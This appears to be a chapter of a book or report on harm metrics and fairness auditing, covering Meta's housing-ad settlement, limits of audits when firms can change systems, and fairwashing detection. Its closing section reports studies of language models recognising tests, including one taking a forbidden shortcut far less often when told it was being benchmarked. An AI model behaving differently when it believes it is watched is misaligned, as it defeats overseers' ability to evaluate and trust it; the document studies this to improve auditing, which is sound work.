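Version 2 is more popular and does more damage. The last row shows that its ratings are also no use for detecting harm. With version 1, 2.8% of the users who approved lost money, compared with 3.8% of those who did not. With version 2, it was 5.3% and 2.9%, so users who approved were more likely to have lost money. A company that had checked its ratings only on version 1 might have considered them a rough guide to harm, which was no longer true once it released version 2. The company has to repeat the comparison whenever the model changes, particularly if it has used the ratings to train the model.

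## Choosing units, baselines and thresholds: the Meta housing-ad settlement

A company that promises to reduce a harm has to specify what it will count, what it will compare the count with, and how large a difference it will accept. These choices can determine whether keeping the promise helps anyone. In 2022, Meta settled a case about housing ads by agreeing to deliver them more evenly between men and women and between people of different races, and it then met its numerical targets. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's new system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They confirmed that it made delivery more even, but found that fewer people saw the ads.

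### The settlement and its metric

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses the eligible audience for an ad, and Meta's algorithms then select which of those people see it. A landlord might aim an ad at every adult in a city and still reach mostly white people, because the algorithms predict that they are more likely to click. People who aren't shown the ad have no way of knowing, so they can't complain or report the harm in a survey.

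The US Justice Department alleged in June 2022 that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. In the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" (VRS). It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

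The purpose of VRS is to make the audience an ad reaches resemble the audience it could have reached. The settlement measures the difference in impressions, where one impression is one display of an ad to one person. The calculation needs two figures for each group:

- The eligible share starts from everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It is the group's share of all the ads, of any kind, that these people saw in that time.
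- The delivered share is the group's share of the impressions of the ad in question.

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible share of 0.5, but 0.4 of an ad's impressions go to men and 0.6 to women. The variance is:

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match each group's share of the eligible audience. For race, the sum covers four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other.

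The targets concern coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. They rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table gives the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Guidehouse, a reviewer that Meta pays under the settlement, recalculates coverage every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed the results for May to August, and an earlier report confirmed those for January to April.

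| Limit on variance | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex: 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex: 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race: 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race: 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta also met a slightly lower set of targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Smaller ads do not count at all.

### What the limits and the baseline allow

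A 10% limit still allows a large gap between groups. In the example above, the variance is exactly 10%, so the ad passes, but men received 0.8 times their eligible share and women 1.2 times theirs. The ratio is 0.67, below the 0.8 that practitioners often accept as a minimum when they compare groups. At a variance of 5%, the ratio would be 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, and the ad would pass both tests.

The limit protects small groups even less. Suppose Black users have an eligible share of 8% for an ad, and Meta shows it to none of them. The other groups receive the missing eight percentage points, so the variance is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. The ad meets the 10% limit despite excluding a whole group. It would fail the 5% limit, but 39% of ads are allowed to. These examples follow from the formula, and nobody has shown that Meta's ads behave this way. Both example ads would fail a stricter rule that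 divided each group's delivered share by its eligible share and required the lowest result to be at least 80% of the highest.

The baseline determines which split of an ad's impressions counts as even. Because the eligible share depends on how many ads people have seen, heavy users count for more than light ones. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women fit an ad's targeting, and in the past month the men saw 600 ads each and the women 400. The men's eligible share is 600,000 out of 1,000,000, or 60%. If 60% of the ad's impressions go to men, the variance is zero, even though women are half the possible audience. This baseline is practical because Meta can't show an ad to someone who isn't online. But it is a share of past advertising, which may differ from a group's share of the people looking for a home.

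People without accounts are missing from the baseline. Imana and colleagues uploaded lists of voters with equal numbers of Black and white people, and Meta matched the names to its users. They estimated that Black people made up 43% of the matches. An ad delivered evenly by Meta's standard would therefore have reached more of the white people than the Black people on the original lists.

Technical choices can also matter when results are close to the target. Meta estimates race from surname and local area, and assigns a person to a group if the probability is above 50%. Guidehouse tried a 60% cutoff on simulated data. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, coverage at the 10% limit rose by 2.3 points, from 78.5% to 80.8%, though part of the difference may come from noise that Meta adds to protect privacy. This change would have favored Meta, but Meta beat the same target by only 1.9 points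 in the first four months of 2024, so a change that lowered coverage by as much could have made it miss the target.

A firm can also raise its coverage by leaving awkward cases out of the count. Meta's calculation for January to April 2024 omitted some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as job or credit ads. Guidehouse added them back and found that Meta still met its targets. In the next period, Guidehouse treated every ad with doubtful data as a failure. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, this lowered race coverage at the 10% limit only from 85.5% to 85.3%. This is a good way to deal with missing data, because if a firm still passes when every doubtful case counts against it, the missing data can't explain the pass.

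### How a platform could comply without helping anyone

Imana and colleagues identify three gaps in the settlement. The first is that it counts impressions instead of people. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Both sexes receive 100 impressions, so the variance is zero. Counted by people, men make up 100 of the 101 reached, and the variance is 0.49. Showing someone an ad twice may be useful, since people overlook ads, but showing it to the same woman 100 times doesn't inform anyone else about the housing. Imana and colleagues recommend calculating variance from reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

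Another gap is that every ad above the minimum size counts equally, so an ad with 1,000 impressions contributes as much to coverage as one with a million. Under the race target, Meta can exceed the 10% limit on 19% of ads, and nothing in the terms prevents those from being the largest.

To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues sampled about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes data on their size. The ads had 1.3 billion impressions in total, most of them from a few very large campaigns.

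| Ads exempt from the limit | Impressions exempt if Meta chose ads at random | Impressions exempt if Meta chose the largest ads |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (race, 10% limit) | 19% | 78.9% |
| 39% (race, 5% limit) | 39% | 90.3% |

A platform could therefore report that 81% of its ads complied even though those ads accounted for only 21.1% of impressions. This assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ones, which Imana and colleagues consider consistent with other data from Meta.

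The calculation shows what the terms permit, but there is no evidence that Meta has taken advantage of them. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against the idea that Meta favours the smallest ads. From May to August 2024, race coverage at the 10% limit was 85.5% for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and 83.8% for all ads with at least 300, so ads with 300 to 1,000 impressions did worse. But these figures don't show whether ads with a million impressions did worse than those with 2,000.

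Guidehouse could calculate what share of all impressions comes from ads within the limit, because Meta already sends it the impressions and variance of each ad. Imana and colleagues recommend a similar check and suggest separate coverage targets for ads of different sizes. Either measure would stop a platform from meeting the target mostly with small ads.

The last gap is levelling down. The metric depends only on shares, so it is indifferent to how many people see an ad. Suppose an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, each of them once, from an audience in which both have an eligible share of 0.5. Meta could eliminate the variance in several ways:

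| | Men reached | Women reached | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 | 400 | 0.10 |
| Reach more women | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Reach more women and fewer men | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Reach fewer men | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Reach fewer of both | 300 | 300 | 0 |

In the last two cases, no woman hears about a home she would otherwise have missed. Imana and colleagues cite simulations by Baumann and colleagues in which fairness rules for ad delivery risked this outcome unless the rules also kept total impressions from falling. The settlement has no such condition.

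### Running the same ad with and without VRS

To find out what VRS does in practice, Imana and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms and ran each one twice, once with VRS and once without. VRS applies automatically to any ad the advertiser labels as housing, and Meta requires that label on real housing ads. So the researchers used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and insurance, and labelled one copy of each as housing.

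The researchers used six ads, tested each for differences by race and by sex, and repeated every test on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list people's race and sex. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their region. For the race tests, the researchers therefore chose only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, which let them tell a viewer's race from the region.

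Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS, so there was less to correct. VRS therefore did what the settlement required, at least for these ads.

But with VRS the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Because the budget was fixed, these are largely the same result. If $20 reaches 1,000 people without VRS and 902 with it, the cost per 1,000 rises from $20 to about $22.17.

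The way VRS works may explain the extra cost. Whenever there is room to show a user an ad, Meta runs an auction in which the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta normally sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf, and VRS multiplies that bid to make the ad more or less likely to win. For example, an ad with a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02 has a total value of 0.12 and loses to a rival with 0.13. If VRS raises the bid by a fifth, the total becomes 0.14 and the ad wins. Higher bids use up the budget faster, so the ad can reach fewer people. Meta does not tell advertisers about these adjustments or what they cost.

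Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the results for the hair-product ad, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In four of the six pairs, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared (Black and white users, or men and women). In a fifth, the number reached fell substantially in one group without a corresponding rise in the other. Missing a hair-product ad does no harm, but if VRS had the same effect on a housing ad, both groups would hear about fewer homes.

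### How far to trust the test

The test's main weakness is its baseline. Outsiders can't see how many ads each group saw in the past month, so Imana and colleagues estimated the eligible shares by averaging the delivered shares of all the ads that ran with VRS. This is partly circular, because ads that ran with VRS will tend to lie close to their own average, whether or not that average matches the true eligible shares.

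The average delivered share for Black users was 42%, and they made up 43% of the accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists. For men, both figures were 45%. The two methods agree closely, so the estimated baseline is probably about right.

The two copies of each ad also went to different audiences, to prevent them from competing with each other. Differences in competition from other advertisers could therefore have affected the results for any one pair, and repeating each test on only three audiences does not fully remove this problem. All the ads were small and ran in one state, and the tests for race compared only Black and white users. Most importantly, none of the ads was for housing. The study provides good evidence that VRS can reduce reach, but the reduction for a typical housing ad could be larger or smaller than 10%.

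The harm behind the lawsuit is that people miss out on homes because of their race or sex. Neither the settlement's metric nor the study measures this, which would require following people from the ad to the application and the lease. Reach is still closer to that harm than impressions are, because someone who never sees an ad can't respond to it.

### The same system with weaker results

In January 2023, Inman's *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023) reported that Meta would eventually extend VRS to ads for jobs and credit. The settlement did not require this. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product ad under each label on three audiences:

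| Label on the ad | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

With the estimated eligible share at 42%, the variance stayed above 10% for the job and credit labels. The test used only one ad, so it can't establish how VRS treats job ads in general. Meta has no legal obligation to meet the housing targets for other ads, but Imana and colleagues argue that it should publish any targets it uses for them. Until it does, Meta can truthfully say that it applies VRS to job ads, and people may wrongly assume that VRS works as well for those ads as it does for housing ads.

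The legal targets for housing ads were temporary too, because the settlement bound Meta only during its term. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced court oversight through 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended the settlement, Meta has since been free to loosen the targets or switch VRS off, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. Anyone who promises to reduce a harm should specify who will keep measuring it after the promise expires.

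### Was the loss of reach necessary?

Meta could argue that more even delivery inevitably costs more, since some people are more expensive to reach. To test this, Imana and colleagues ran the same ad as a single $20 campaign with VRS and, as a simple alternative, as four $5 campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

They made 36 such comparisons, again using six ads. In the vast majority, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. If this holds for housing ads, at least part of the loss of reach under VRS comes from Meta's design rather than from the goal of even delivery.

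Splitting the budget also has problems. Equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions, and adding groups quickly increases the number of campaigns. Many advertisers don't know the race of their audience, and the settlement bars them from targeting housing ads by race or sex, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them. Imana and colleagues also compared the method with VRS, not with an ordinary ad that had neither treatment. They offer it as proof that better designs exist and don't claim that it is the best one.

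Platforms could also ask users which ads about economic opportunities they want to see, instead of guessing what is relevant to them, as Ebadolahi (2025) recommends in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. Someone looking for a flat could then ask for housing ads, whatever the algorithms predict about people like them. Some people may not know about the setting or use it, so a platform would still have to measure whether some groups see fewer housing ads.

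### A checklist for targets

Before accepting a target, an evaluator should work out the worst result that would still meet it. For the housing settlement, this takes a few lines of arithmetic that anyone could have done before the parties signed. The table applies the same approach to the benefits office's fraud software.

| Choice | What to ask | Example for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Does each person count once? | One claimant flagged three times is one victim, but each lost week of payment also counts |
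| Baseline | Who is missing from the comparison, and who counts more than others? | Include entitled people who stopped claiming after an accusation |
| Threshold | What could happen to the smallest group without breaching the limit? | Set a maximum rate of wrongly stopped payments for every group |
| Weighting | How few people could benefit while the target is met? | Count claimants, so that a small branch does not weigh as much as a large one |
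| Exclusions | Would the result still pass if every excluded case were a failure? | Count unresolved appeals as wrongly stopped payments |
| Floor | Could any group end up worse off than before? | No group's rate of wrongly stopped payments may rise |
| Duration | When does the obligation end? | Keep publishing the figures for as long as the software is in use |

In the earlier example, the software wrongly stops payments to 320 entitled claimants in group A (0.4%) and 280 in group B (1.4%). The office could close the gap between these rates by harming more people in group A. A better target is a maximum rate of 0.4% for each group. Meeting it would leave at most 320 victims in group A and 80 in group B, at least 200 fewer in total than before.

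The office could still meet the better target by flagging nobody, so it should report missed frauds too. It could also meet the target while leaving the remaining 400 victims without money for longer than the current six weeks. If each lost nine weeks of payment, the total would be 3,600 weeks, the same as now. The target therefore needs a second limit, on the total weeks of lost payment.

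## What a fairness audit of limited size can guarantee

An outside auditor checking whether a firm is meeting its agreed target can usually inspect only some of the system's decisions. If the firm is honest, a random sample of moderate size gives a good estimate of the rest. But if the firm knows which decisions the auditor inspected and can change the system afterwards, the audit guarantees very little about the decisions that weren't inspected.

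### How far the gap can grow after the audit

*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how little an audit of limited size can guarantee. In its model, a firm's system makes yes-or-no decisions about a known list of people from two groups. An auditor picks at most *B* of these people (*B* is the audit budget), sees the decisions about them, and certifies the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups' approval rates. The firm may then switch to any other system that makes the same decisions about the people the auditor picked, so repeating the audit with the same people will give the same result.

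A lender with 1,000 applicants in each group approves 500 in group A and 450 in group B, so the gap in approval rates is 0.05. Reversing any of the 500 refusals in group A or the 450 approvals in group B would widen the gap, so the number of such decisions is *N* = 950. Each reversal adds 1/1,000, so reversing all of them would add 0.95 and bring the gap to 1, with everyone in group A approved and everyone in group B refused.

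Every one of these 950 decisions that the auditor inspects is one the lender can no longer reverse. If the auditor spends a budget of 200 entirely on them, 750 remain, and the gap can still grow by 0.75, from 0.05 to 0.80. Verma and colleagues' first theorem puts this in general form. However the auditor chooses, the firm can widen the gap by at least

(N − B) / s_max

where s_max is the size of the larger group. (If *B* is greater than *N*, the minimum is zero.) To hold the growth to 0.05, the auditor has to leave no more than 50 of the 950 decisions uninspected, which takes 900 inspections.

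Even this assumes that the auditor knows whom the lender approved before choosing whom to inspect. An auditor who picks people at random will use more than half the budget on decisions whose reversal would narrow the gap. The last column shows the average result of picking at random.

| Decisions inspected, out of 2,000 | Possible growth, best choice | Possible growth, random choice |
|---|---|---|
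| 200 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 900 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 1,895 | 0 | 0.05 |

When the groups differ in size, the formula understates how much the lender can widen the gap. Suppose group B has only 200 members, of whom the lender approves 90. A reversal in group B now moves the gap by 0.005, five times as much as one in group A, so an auditor with 50 inspections should use them all on approvals in group B. The lender can still reverse the other 40 approvals there and all 500 refusals in group A, which widens the gap by 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70. The formula gives only (590 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.54 because it divides the number of reversals by the size of the larger group. When the groups are equal in size, every reversal moves the gap by the same amount and the bound is tight, meaning that the best choice of inspections limits the growth to exactly what the formula gives.

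But it is tight only for a gap that grows in group A's favour. An auditor who makes 900 inspections among the 950 decisions has not checked the other 1,050, which are the lender's approvals in group A and refusals in group B. The lender could reverse those decisions and open a large gap in favour of group B. Keeping the gap below 0.10 in both directions would take 1,800 inspections.

The auditor also faces a conflict between blocking changes and describing the system accurately. The decisions worth blocking are refusals in group A and approvals in group B, so a sample made up only of these would make it look as if the lender refused everyone in group A. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor who inspects equal numbers from each group and whose sample must show a gap within some tolerance of the true one. For groups of equal size *s*, the possible growth is then

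(N − (B / 2)(1 + t)) / s

where *t* is the certified gap plus the tolerance. With 200 inspections and a tolerance of 0.05, *t* is 0.10 and the gap can grow by 0.84 instead of 0.75.

A larger population requires more inspections. If the lender has 100,000 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the auditor needs 90,000 inspections to hold the growth to 0.05. If the lender could not change its system, a random sample of about 1,500 applicants would be enough to estimate the gap to within 0.05, however many applicants there were. Margins of error in audit reports normally use this second calculation, so they don't cover a firm that changes its system later.

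### How realistic the worst case is

The theorem assumes that the firm can build a system that produces any pattern of decisions. Large neural networks come close to this, since they can memorise arbitrary answers. The theorem also assumes that the firm knows exactly which decisions the auditor inspected, and that the auditor never inspects any others.

Finally, it assumes a firm that wants the largest possible gap, regardless of the consequences. A real lender that refused everyone in group B would lose good customers and soon attract attention. But much smaller changes can do serious damage. Increasing the gap from 0.05 to 0.15 requires reversing 100 decisions, and the auditor would have to inspect 850 decisions to rule that out.

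A firm has much less room to change its decisions after an audit if its system is simple. Suppose a lender ranks 1,000 applicants by income and approves everyone above a cutoff. An auditor can check the applicant in the middle, then the one in the middle of the half that contains the cutoff, and so on. Ten checks find the cutoff and so reveal all 1,000 decisions. If the lender keeps to a single cutoff, it can't change any of the other 990 decisions without contradicting one of the ten the auditor saw.

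According to Verma and colleagues, Yan and Zhang introduced manipulation-proof auditing in 2022. Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that once a firm's models are flexible enough, no auditing strategy based only on the models' decisions can do better than choosing cases at random. An auditor needs to know what kind of model the firm uses to choose cases well. In Yan and Zhang's version, the firm supplies this information, so the guarantee depends on the firm's honesty unless the auditor can inspect the model.

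Verma and colleagues' experiments confirm that model flexibility matters. They used datasets on student performance, German credit applicants and the COMPAS reoffending tool. After each simulated audit, they searched for the most biased model that still gave the auditor the same answers. The gap always increased less than in the worst case. On the COMPAS data, the increase was very small for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, once the auditor had inspected more than about 50 decisions.

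The auditor also did better by inspecting cases close to the model's cutoff than by choosing cases at random. On the student data, this helped more with a neural network than with logistic regression. These results suggest that a small audit of a simple scoring rule can be very useful, provided the firm keeps to that kind of rule. They are weaker evidence about large models, because the neural network tested had only three layers.

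### Evidence the firm does not know about

The theorem assumes that the firm gives the auditor the same answers it gives its customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* considers a firm that gives them different answers. Similar discrepancies have occurred before, whether or not they were deliberate. In one data-sharing programme, scientists found that the data Meta had given them was inconsistent. Critics of a later study of Facebook's recommendations found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the research than before it.

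The paper's auditor checks whether the firm's answers are fair and whether they are plausible given what the auditor already knows about the task. For example, the auditor might have a set of loan applications and know which applicants repaid. If the firm knows what the auditor will count as plausible, the second test is useless, because the firm can choose answers that pass both. The researchers proved that this holds for any kind of prior knowledge, so a public dataset offers no protection and the auditor has to collect evidence privately.

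With private evidence, the auditor compares the firm's answers with the known outcomes and becomes suspicious if too many disagree. Suppose honest models get at least 900 of 1,000 cases right, so the auditor tolerates up to 100 errors. A firm whose real model makes 80 errors changes 60 answers to look fair. If all 60 original answers were correct, the total rises to 140 errors and the auditor notices. If 30 of the changes happen to correct errors and the other 30 introduce new ones, the total stays at 80 and the firm passes.

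If the known outcomes show no gap between the groups, the fair answers are also the most accurate ones, and the auditor cannot detect a firm that gives them. The auditor is most likely to detect such a firm when removing the gap from the known outcomes would mean changing nearly as many of them as the number of errors the auditor tolerates.

The researchers simulated audits with census data from Minnesota, where models predicted who had a job, and with photographs of celebrities, where models predicted features such as whether the person was smiling. Firms could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the audit budget from 100 cases to 5,000, the gap a firm could hide fell to zero for smiling, but it stayed above zero at every budget in the other three tests.

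Smiling was different because it is easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. Whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime is much harder to predict, so the method is likely to be weakest for many of the decisions that matter most to people.

It also relies on the private outcomes being correct. If the auditor treats past arrests as a correct record of who committed a crime, an honest firm with a better model could look suspicious. The calculations avoid this problem by assuming that an honest firm always stays within the limit, but a real auditor would have to show that it does.

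### Two records of the same decisions

Auditors do not need to know the right answers if they can get a second record of what the firm decided. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues note in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that regulators often get their data through a channel the firm runs for that purpose. If this channel is the auditor's only source and gives fair answers, no number of queries will reveal that customers get different ones. The auditor can detect the difference by comparing the channel's answers with those customers see.

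For the benefits office, the second record could be the letters that claimants received. Some letters will not match the office's file even if the office is honest, because of misspelt names or missing dates. If matching is right with probability *p* for an honest office, and the office has altered a share γ of the decisions in its file, the expected share of mismatches is

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

Suppose a claimants' organisation collects 100 letters and *p* is 0.95. An honest office will produce about five mismatches, and ten or more only 3% of the time, so the auditor investigates if there are at least ten. If the office has altered a tenth of its file, the expected number rises to 14, and the auditor has a 91% chance of noticing. If the matching method were worse and *p* were 0.80, an honest office would produce about 20 mismatches. The auditor would have to wait for 28 to keep false accusations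 similarly rare, and the chance of noticing the alterations would fall to just over a third.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the approach on a model that predicted which Americans earned more than $50,000. The model gave women the favourable prediction much less often than men, with an impact ratio of 0.24. In the simulation, the firm needed to change about 32% of its unfavourable answers about women to reach a ratio of 0.8 in the audit. The second source contained first names but not gender, so the auditor guessed gender from the names, with 94.2% accuracy. The auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time using 127 cross-checks out of a budget of 750 queries.

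The paper also reports that detection is certain with around 340 cross-checks. That number conflicts with the budget split given alongside it, which assigns 90% of the 750 queries, or 675, to cross-checks, so the 70% figure is safer to quote. Each query used for cross-checking also leaves one fewer for estimating the system's fairness, and an auditor with a small budget may not be able to do both well.

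The second record must show how the firm really treats people, and the firm must not be able to tell which records the auditor will compare. The firm also should not supply the estimate of how often honest records disagree. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a firm which controls this estimate can make its alterations look like ordinary noise. The office's statement that "about 15% of letters never match" would therefore need independent confirmation.

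During the 2024 European elections, researchers found that the data TikTok supplied to them differed from what its public interface showed. Such a mismatch does not show that a firm meant to deceive, because faulty software could also cause it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues sensibly judge whether a system is unfair separately from whether the firm's answers are reliable.

### Auditing again without notice

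The theorem depends on the firm learning which decisions are safe from inspection before it changes the system. An auditor can prevent this by drawing a new random sample from decisions the firm has already made. The firm can't change those decisions, and it can't use the first audit to predict which ones will be in the new sample.

Verma and colleagues leave repeated audits to future research, but ordinary sampling theory gives an idea of what they could achieve. Suppose the lender passes its audit with a gap of 0.05, then changes its system so that it approves 60% of group A and 35% of group B. Later, without warning, the auditor checks 100 new applicants from each group and raises an alarm if the gap in the sample is above 0.166, which would happen 5% of the time if nothing had changed. This audit has an 89% chance of detecting the change. A single audit with the same number of inspections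 that the lender knew about would have allowed a gap of 0.80.

Small changes are harder to catch. If the gap grows only from 0.05 to 0.10, an audit has a 17% chance of raising an alarm. Eight such audits would have a 78% chance of raising at least one, but also a 34% chance of raising a false alarm if the lender had changed nothing. The auditor should instead pool all 1,600 applicants in one calculation, which has a 64% chance of detecting the smaller change with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

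A surprise audit may not be legally possible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* notes that regulators currently have to notify platforms in advance. Notice does less harm if the audit covers the preceding months, because the firm can prepare its staff and documents but can't change the decisions it has already made about applicants. The auditor still needs reliable records of those decisions, and applicants' letters or bank statements are a good way to check them.

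### Holding the firm to the audited model

A firm could also prove that it has not changed its model. The simplest way is to publish a digital fingerprint of the model before the audit. This is a short code calculated from the model file, and any change to the file produces a different code. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the same, but the firm might be using another file to make its decisions. Cryptographers have developed stronger methods, in which the firm proves that the certified model produced a particular answer, without revealing how the model works.

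If such a proof accompanied every decision, the firm could no longer use one model for the auditor and another for the public, so an audit would be subject only to ordinary sampling error. But *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes these methods as intrusive and technically restrictive, and says that they have not been adopted yet and that current regulation does not support them.

A proof about the model also doesn't cover the rest of the organisation. Staff may overrule the model more often for one group, or the firm may change how it collects the model's input data. The applicants may also change, even if the firm does nothing differently. Suppose the certified model approves everyone who earns more than £30,000, which includes 50% of group A and 45% of group B. If wages then fall in an industry where many members of group B work, and only 35% of group B still earn enough,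 the gap in approval rates grows from 0.05 to 0.15 while every proof remains valid. A certificate should therefore expire after a fixed period, as well as whenever the firm updates the model.

### Watching what happens to people

An auditor who monitors live outcomes doesn't need to know which model is in use. If an outside body receives the result of every decision, the firm has no uninspected decisions to change. The reviewer in Meta's housing case came close to this by recalculating the results of the company's housing ads every four months, but it used data that Meta supplied. To avoid relying on a benefits office's own data, a regulator could ask the office's bank for a list of stopped payments. The office would find it difficult to falsify that list without paying the claimants.

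The bank would not know which payments the office had stopped wrongly, so somebody would still have to recheck cases. In the earlier example, the office wrongly stopped 600 payments a year, or 50 a month. Suppose a software change doubles this to 100 a month. If the monitor rechecks every stopped payment, the increase will be obvious within a month, after about 50 extra people have lost their money.

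Rechecking a random tenth of the cases takes less work but detects a change more slowly. The monitor would normally find about five wrongly stopped payments a month, and could investigate when it finds ten or more. Without any change, it would still find that many by chance in about 3% of months. After the change, it would have a 54% chance of finding ten or more in any month. On average, more than 90 additional people would lose their payments before it noticed.

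Monitoring can detect harm whether it comes from a new model, careless staff or a change in the economy, but only after someone has suffered it. Some outcomes also take a long time to appear, such as when a borrower defaults two years after getting a loan. Monitoring therefore works best alongside an audit before release, which can catch the worst faults before they harm anyone.

### When a language model recognises a test

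These methods were designed for systems that always make the same decision about the same case. A language model may answer differently if someone asks twice or rewords the application slightly, so even the decisions the auditor inspected could change. It may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The auditor can then get an unrepresentative result even if the firm provides the same model that the public uses and intends no deception.

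Models now often consider this possibility. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

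In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model may consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic looked for cases where the model did act on it by examining signals inside the model during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that recognising the test appeared to influence a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

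Small experiments suggest that a model can look safer than it is when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days with a single task and calls it very tentative.

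Causal evidence also comes from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed some of the model's internal features associated with recognising fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Suppressing these features may also have disturbed other parts of the model, but we would expect this result if recognising tests had been improving its behaviour.

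The bias can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. So how a model interprets the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it recognises one.

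None of these studies measured differences between groups of people, so the size of the effect on a fairness audit is unknown. It is still a concern, because the purpose of a fairness audit is often easy to guess. If an auditor submits two job applications that differ only in the name, Emily or Lakisha, a capable model may well work out what the auditor is looking for. Auditors should at least separate such pairs and mix them with many ordinary applications.

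Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test can leave too few to measure the gap between groups precisely. If an auditor submits 1,000 applications from each group and the model mentions a test in 96% of them, only about 40 from each group remain, and the margin of error for the gap would be about 22 percentage points. The model could also have recognised the test in some of the remaining runs without mentioning it.

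Technical commitment helps less here than it does with simpler systems, because a proof that the certified model produced a decision does not show that it would have made the same decision during an audit. An auditor can learn more by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an OpenAI method that reduces the difference between the two by testing how a new model would respond to real conversations, with identifying details removed. Material from real users gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

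But these conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get them. When only the firm can run the most realistic test, it also decides what to report. Auditors of loans, jobs and benefits are in a better position because the people affected have their own records of what the firm decided and can choose to share them.

An auditor could take 1,000 such decisions and submit the same applications twice more, once through the firm's ordinary process and once as an openly declared audit. The ordinary resubmission shows how often the model's decisions change by chance. If 4% of decisions change in the ordinary resubmission and 9% change in the declared audit, the model probably behaves differently when it is openly audited. The auditor should then check which group the additional changes favour. If they mostly turn refusals into approvals for group B,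 the audit understates the gap that applicants face.

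## Who measures, what is published and what false claims cost

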